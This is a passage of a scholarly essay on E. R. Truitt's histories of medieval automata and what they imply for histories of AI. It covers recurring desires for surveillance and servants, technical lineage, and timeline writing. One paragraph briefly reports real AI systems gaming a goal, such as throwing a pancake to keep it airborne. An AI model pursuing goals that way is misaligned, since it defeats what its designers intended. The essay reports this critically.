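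Truitt states that magical and demonic causes remained "equally plausible." If she is right, writers gave mechanical explanations more often because there were more machines to describe, not because they had come to see the older explanations as mistaken. People who saw a machine did not necessarily believe that its mechanism moved it. An article in the London Review of Books, *Its rolling furious eyes*, asks whether the first audience of a clockwork monk thought that technology, faith or something else was moving it.

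The answer works less well for Boyle. He was writing about Strasbourg's second clock, from the 1570s, whose builders had reused the medieval rooster, so Truitt can point to a real link with medieval automata. But Boyle used the clock to argue that nature runs by God's design, without any intelligence of its own. This leaves much less room for the other causes that medieval writers had accepted. A history of those causes that ends with Boyle does seem to have been leading toward his view, even if Truitt did not intend it.

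Gulizia also questions the evidence. Medieval poets learned ekphrasis, the art of describing an object so vividly that the audience seems to see it, and some spent hundreds of lines on a single device. He suggests that the *Roman de Troie* belongs more to the history of ekphrasis than to that of making automata. *Fugitive Figures*, a study of automata in Old French narrative, lends some support by noting that romance writers never had to draw up plans, forge parts or work out why a machine had failed.

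Truitt has good reasons for reading fiction and chronicle together. Medieval readers did not divide them as we do, and they accepted Guido's account of Troy as history. She also suggests that Robert of Artois could have taken the idea for Hesdin from romances, though she thinks it equally likely that he learned of such gardens in Sicily. The clerks at Hesdin called some of the figures *ymaginetes*, which recalls the *ymages* of the romances. Even before anyone in Latin Europe could build automata, she writes, the ones in texts were "as much a part of medieval European culture" as the rude drawings in the margins of manuscripts. Sunderland goes further in *Emotions, History and Presence in Benoît de Sainte-Maure's Roman de Troie*, arguing that Benoît's long descriptions are themselves a way of doing history because they bring the past to the audience's senses.

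Descriptions like Benoît's are poor evidence of what anyone could make, and Truitt does not rely on them for that. They are much better evidence of which explanations an audience would accept, since a poet who wanted to amaze people still had to choose a cause. They are less reliable on how often people used each explanation in ordinary life, because that poet had good reason to prefer necromancy to a water-powered mechanism.

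## What Truitt's approach asks of histories of AI

Truitt has written about AI by name at least three times. In 2020 she contributed "Demons and Devices", a chapter on artificial intelligence "before AI", to *AI Narratives*, a collection from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Its editors define AI broadly, as "any machine that is imagined as intelligent", so Truitt can discuss medieval AI without claiming that anyone had built it. According to Henrickson (2020), who reviewed the collection, Truitt focuses on stories in which such machines keep a social hierarchy in place. Truitt writes that the desire to use AI for spying, policing and slave labour "appears equally in the medieval period and in the now". She then asks, "so what does that tell us about now?" Truitt is using the Middle Ages to question modern AI, rather than to trace what they contributed to it, as a history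 of progress would.

Truitt's essay on Homer and al-Jazari's wheeled servants first appeared as "Made, Not Born" in Aifric Campbell's *The Love Makers* (2021), a novel published with twelve essays about robots and AI. Scarlett, one of the two main characters, is reluctant to sell a flying machine modelled on the blowfly to a company that wants "drones that make up their own minds". The other, Gurl, loves a companion robot called Roxanne and tells her that "friends are made, not born". Truitt was writing for readers who had just finished this story, which may be why her essay focuses on what people want from robots and says little about how anyone built them.

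In the most recent piece, *Intelligent Artifice* (Social Science Computer Review, April 2026), Truitt introduces four essays on machine learning "from the Middle Ages to the Enlightenment". She finds "unexpected elements of continuity with contemporary discussions" of AI, so the continuity is in what people say about thinking machines.

Three essays that the same journal published within a few weeks are probably among the four. *The Black Box, Animated Idols, and Racialization* (2026) is about devices whose workings are hidden from their users. People often complain about this in AI today, and Latin and Arabic writers in the medieval Mediterranean often discussed it too. *The Human Soul and its Deceptions* (2026) deals with early modern comparisons between people and machines. *Writing as an 18th-Century Automaton* (2026) takes the mechanical writer from the Jaquet-Droz workshop, which would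 usually be treated as part of the history of AI, and instead treats AI as "a chapter in the history of writing".

### Recurring desires and technical descent

People in different centuries can want the same thing without having heard of each other. A historian can show that a desire recurred by finding it in two places, but showing that one technology descended from another requires a chain of makers, books or machines between them.

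Surveillance is a good example of a recurring desire. Medieval writers credited the Roman poet Virgil with a set of wooden statues, one for each province of the empire. In Truitt's account, each statue held a bell that rang if its province threatened to revolt, and a bronze horseman pointed toward the danger. *Medieval Automata*, a conference paper, describes a nastier device from the writings of Alonso Tostado, a fifteenth-century Spanish theologian. This was a metal head at Tábara that could identify any Jew nearby, even one whom nobody knew. The paper compares it with preventative policing, which is presented to the public as a safety measure. The companies that sell such policing tools could want a machine that picks out suspects without being influenced by Tostado.

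An article in Communications of the ACM traces one short line of influence in AI's technical history. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had argued that neurons worked as binary switches and were therefore equivalent to statements in formal logic. Their work inspired John von Neumann when he was planning a computer, and he called its parts "organs" and its storage "memory". A historian can say who read whom in this case and what he took from it, but nobody has found a similar chain of influence from a medieval court to a computer.

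That gap is one reason for Truitt to concentrate on desires. Another is that most of her evidence from the Latin West is literary, and a poem about a golden archer at least shows that someone wanted one. Truitt's own stated reason is that a longer history shows "continuities and divergences", which help people criticise present-day ideas about robots and AI.

Truitt usually distinguishes the two kinds of connection. For example, she calls the scented breath of Queen Ysolt's statue "conceptually similar" to the sexual automata of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, which imitated bodily secretions, but she does not say that their makers had read the romance. Her source for the later devices is Cohen's *Human Robots in Myth and Science*.

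### Why the desires recur

Truitt explains the recurrence mostly in terms of power. She writes that across cultures, robots and AI have served elites, often by guarding boundaries and watching the people those elites rule. Kevin LaGrandeur, in a chapter on the Renaissance that Henrickson quotes, thinks that artificial slaves reflect "an archetypal need to supersede our natural limits". If he is right, stories of artificial servants should be about as common in societies without courts or slavery as in other societies, whereas Truitt's account implies they should be rarer there. Truitt does not make this comparison in her essay, and it would be hard to make fairly because courts and empires left most of the writing that survives.

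Some of the desires may recur because the stories travelled. In a Buddhist legend that Truitt retells, a young man goes in disguise to the land of the Greeks, where automaton-makers closely guard their craft. He learns it anyway and uses the stolen knowledge to make artificial guards for the Buddha's relics. The legend shows that people in India thought of automata as a Greek speciality, though it does not prove that anyone stole anything. Greek handbooks certainly reached Baghdad. Al-Jazari's wheeled servants resemble the ones on Mount Olympus, perhaps because he had the same wish as the Greeks or perhaps because he knew their stories.

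A story can change its meaning as it recurs. In the early Taoist *Book of Liezi*, a king and his court admire the skill of a man who has made an automaton. In the tales about Albertus Magnus, and later ones about the philosopher René Descartes, ignorant people destroy the automaton out of fear. Truitt uses this contrast to show that context matters. It is also a useful check on her larger claim, because the king in the *Liezi* is as powerful as any ruler in her essay, but she describes him as appreciating good work.

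Explaining the history of AI by something as broad as a desire for control can also make every period look alike. Henrickson complains that the imagined uses of AI in the collection seem to have "changed little over time", and finds its analyses less imaginative than they might be. The complaint is about sixteen chapters, but it also applies to Truitt's argument. If people have wanted obedient machines for three thousand years, that desire cannot explain why chatbots arrived in the 2020s.

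It also cannot explain how the machines go wrong. Gabriel Recchia's chapter, which Henrickson also describes, compares the AI of films with real systems. In films, circuits malfunction and robots rebel, whereas a real system follows its instructions in a way nobody intended, for example by throwing a pancake to keep it in the air as long as possible. The servants in Truitt's essay never make mistakes, and medieval poets had no reason to imagine one that obeyed an order too literally. To explain this kind of failure, a historian needs to know how engineers write a goal for a machine and how the machine pursues it.

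Technical history can also reveal desires that are missing from the medieval material. In the early 1950s, researchers were trying to make machines recognise patterns. Mendon-Plasek finds in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* that people often defended machine learning by pointing to its apparent capacity for "originality", which they hoped would help with situations nobody had foreseen. That hope is nearly the opposite of wanting a servant who does exactly what she was built to do, and a historian who looked only for the wish to control would probably miss it.

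### Whether AI is an innovation

Near the end of the *Love Makers* essay, Truitt concludes that it is "worth challenging assertions that automation and AI are innovations" because such objects are not new. She adds that no technology is transformative if people use it to strengthen those who already have power.

This is wrong as a statement about technique. Descartes argued that an automaton could never convincingly impersonate human intelligence, as *The Human Soul and its Deceptions* recounts. He was right about every automaton of his own time, but chatbots now convincingly impersonate it in writing every day, and they answer questions that no one prepared them for. Al-Jazari's cupbearer came out every seven and a half minutes, and no arrangement of buckets would have let her answer a question.

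Truitt probably did not mean the claim in a technical sense, since the same essay credits makers in the Islamic world with innovations. In her conclusion, she judges machines by whether they change who holds power. A machine that only gives a ruler a better spy does not meet that standard, because the ruler still holds power.

This is a good answer to a company that presents artificial servants as a new idea. It works less well as a general rule, because it makes the claim true by definition. If "transformative" means "takes power away from the powerful", a technology that strengthens them is not transformative. People who say AI will transform society usually mean something wider, including changes to work, medicine and ordinary conversation.

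The rule also doesn't distinguish wanting a power from having it, and fulfilling an old desire can be a large political change. The golden figures in the *Roman de Troie* know what every courtier is thinking, but they exist only in a poem. Real kings had to rely on informers, who could lie or change sides. A king who could actually read his courtiers' thoughts would be much harder to overthrow, and life at his court would be very different, even though the same people would be in charge.

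Truitt ends by suggesting that older histories could help people imagine machines that "liberate the disempowered", and the abstract of *Intelligent Artifice* mentions AI's "liberatory potential", so she does not claim that AI must serve the powerful. In a note to the *Love Makers* essay, she cites a 2020 paper by Michal Luria and colleagues on using historical automata to design future robots. A designer can take an idea from al-Jazari without believing that robotics has been developing from him ever since. Her claim is more convincing when narrowed to two points. The wish for artificial servants and guards is very old, and whether a machine that fulfils it improves society depends a great deal on who controls it.

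### Truitt's work in longer histories

Other writers often put Truitt's material back into a line of development. Patheos' *Whence AI Apostle Ron?* (2025), the second part of a Christian history of AI, correctly says that *Medieval Robots* is about how people saw automata more than about who invented what. But two sentences later the robots "evolve from magical mimics of nature to mechanical marvels". This shift is easy to make because Truitt herself writes of a transition "from magical to mechanical". But she was describing how writers imagined automata, and "evolve" makes it sound as if the robots themselves were developing.

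The order of a book's chapters sometimes has the same effect. In *AI Narratives*, Truitt's chapter comes after one on Homer and before others on Albertus Magnus, the Renaissance and the eighteenth century, under the heading "Antiquity to Modernity". Ordering chapters by date is sensible, but it means that anyone who reads the book straight through reads them as a timeline.

Other writers leave out the Middle Ages even when their work appears alongside Truitt's. The essay after hers in *The Love Makers* is by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, two of the editors of *AI Narratives*. Their opening examples of humanlike machines go from Hephaestus's golden handmaidens to *Blade Runner* and *Westworld*, and then to modern sex robots, which leaves the gap that Truitt calls the missing millennium. This is hardly a serious fault, since they only want a few familiar examples.

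Three other approaches to the long history of AI are worth comparing with Truitt's. In *Gods and Robots* (2018), Adrienne Mayor studies what the subtitle calls "ancient dreams of technology". She and Truitt appeared together on a Templeton World Charity Foundation podcast, *Myths robots and the origins of AI*, which was introduced with a question about the origins of both AI and "our ideas about those intelligences". Mayor's approach is strong on the ideas. Greek myths show that people could imagine an artificial mind long before anyone could build a computer. Her use of modern definitions is risky, though, because a myth that meets them starts to look like a prediction.

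Riskin's "long prehistory" of AI gives more weight to objects that people built. A page from the Open University similarly says that robotics and AI, which many people date to the mid-twentieth century, have "prehistories" in much older traditions of machines that imitated life and intelligence. This approach is useful because an imitation can be a kind of experiment. Someone who builds a mechanical duck has to decide what a duck does, and people who build AI systems face the same sort of decision about thinking. They can be continuing an old inquiry even if they never copied an old machine. But "prehistory" is an awkward name for the earlier work, because it defines that work by what came afterwards.

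In *An introduction to the history of AI*, published in the journal BJHS Themes, Ali, Dick and colleagues warn that a history centred on particular technical systems can hide the larger histories that AI belongs to, such as industrialization, colonialism, militarism and management. Tracing these larger histories is the best of the approaches for explaining why a particular AI system exists and who paid for it, because armies and companies keep records that historians can follow. It leaves little room for medieval automata, since most of the histories they list belong to recent centuries. That omission does less harm than the missing millennium, because the paper is not offering a complete history of artificial servants.

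Truitt shares Ali and colleagues' interest in power but approaches it through comparison. She can show that a company's idea is old, but to show where its product came from she would need the kind of records that Ali and colleagues have in mind. The two approaches would work well together, as long as nobody assumes that a resemblance between two things means one descended from the other.

### Rewriting a timeline entry

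These distinctions are easy to lose in a timeline, where an entry has room for a date, a name and not much else. A timeline of AI might include a line like this one:

> 1206: Al-Jazari invents a programmable robot band.

A reader would reasonably conclude that programming began in 1206 and that computers followed from it. An entry closer to Truitt's approach would say who made or imagined the object, what it was for and what was supposed to make it move. It would also say whether anyone has documented a link to later machines:

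> By 1206, Al-Jazari, an engineer serving a prince in what is now Turkey, had described a boat of mechanical musicians for entertainment at court. He labels the musicians as slaves, and a hidden waterwheel moves them. He says he built his machines, but none survives. He learned from the work of the Banu Musa of ninth-century Baghdad. There is no documented link to modern computers.

This entry is much longer, and a timeline with a hundred like it would be tiring to read. If the editor had to cut it, the statement about later machines would be the most important part to keep, because without it readers will assume a link. The editor could restore "programmable" with a short explanation.

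The talking statue of Albertus Magnus is harder to place on a timeline. The Italian version of the story dates from the 1370s, about ninety years after Albertus died, so the entry would have to move there, leaving the thirteenth century, when he lived, blank. It would have to describe the statue as a writer's invention that works, in the story, because Albertus followed the courses of the planets. It would also have to link the story to later ones, since Truitt treats the eighteenth- and nineteenth-century tales about Descartes's automaton, and E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman" (1816), as versions of it.
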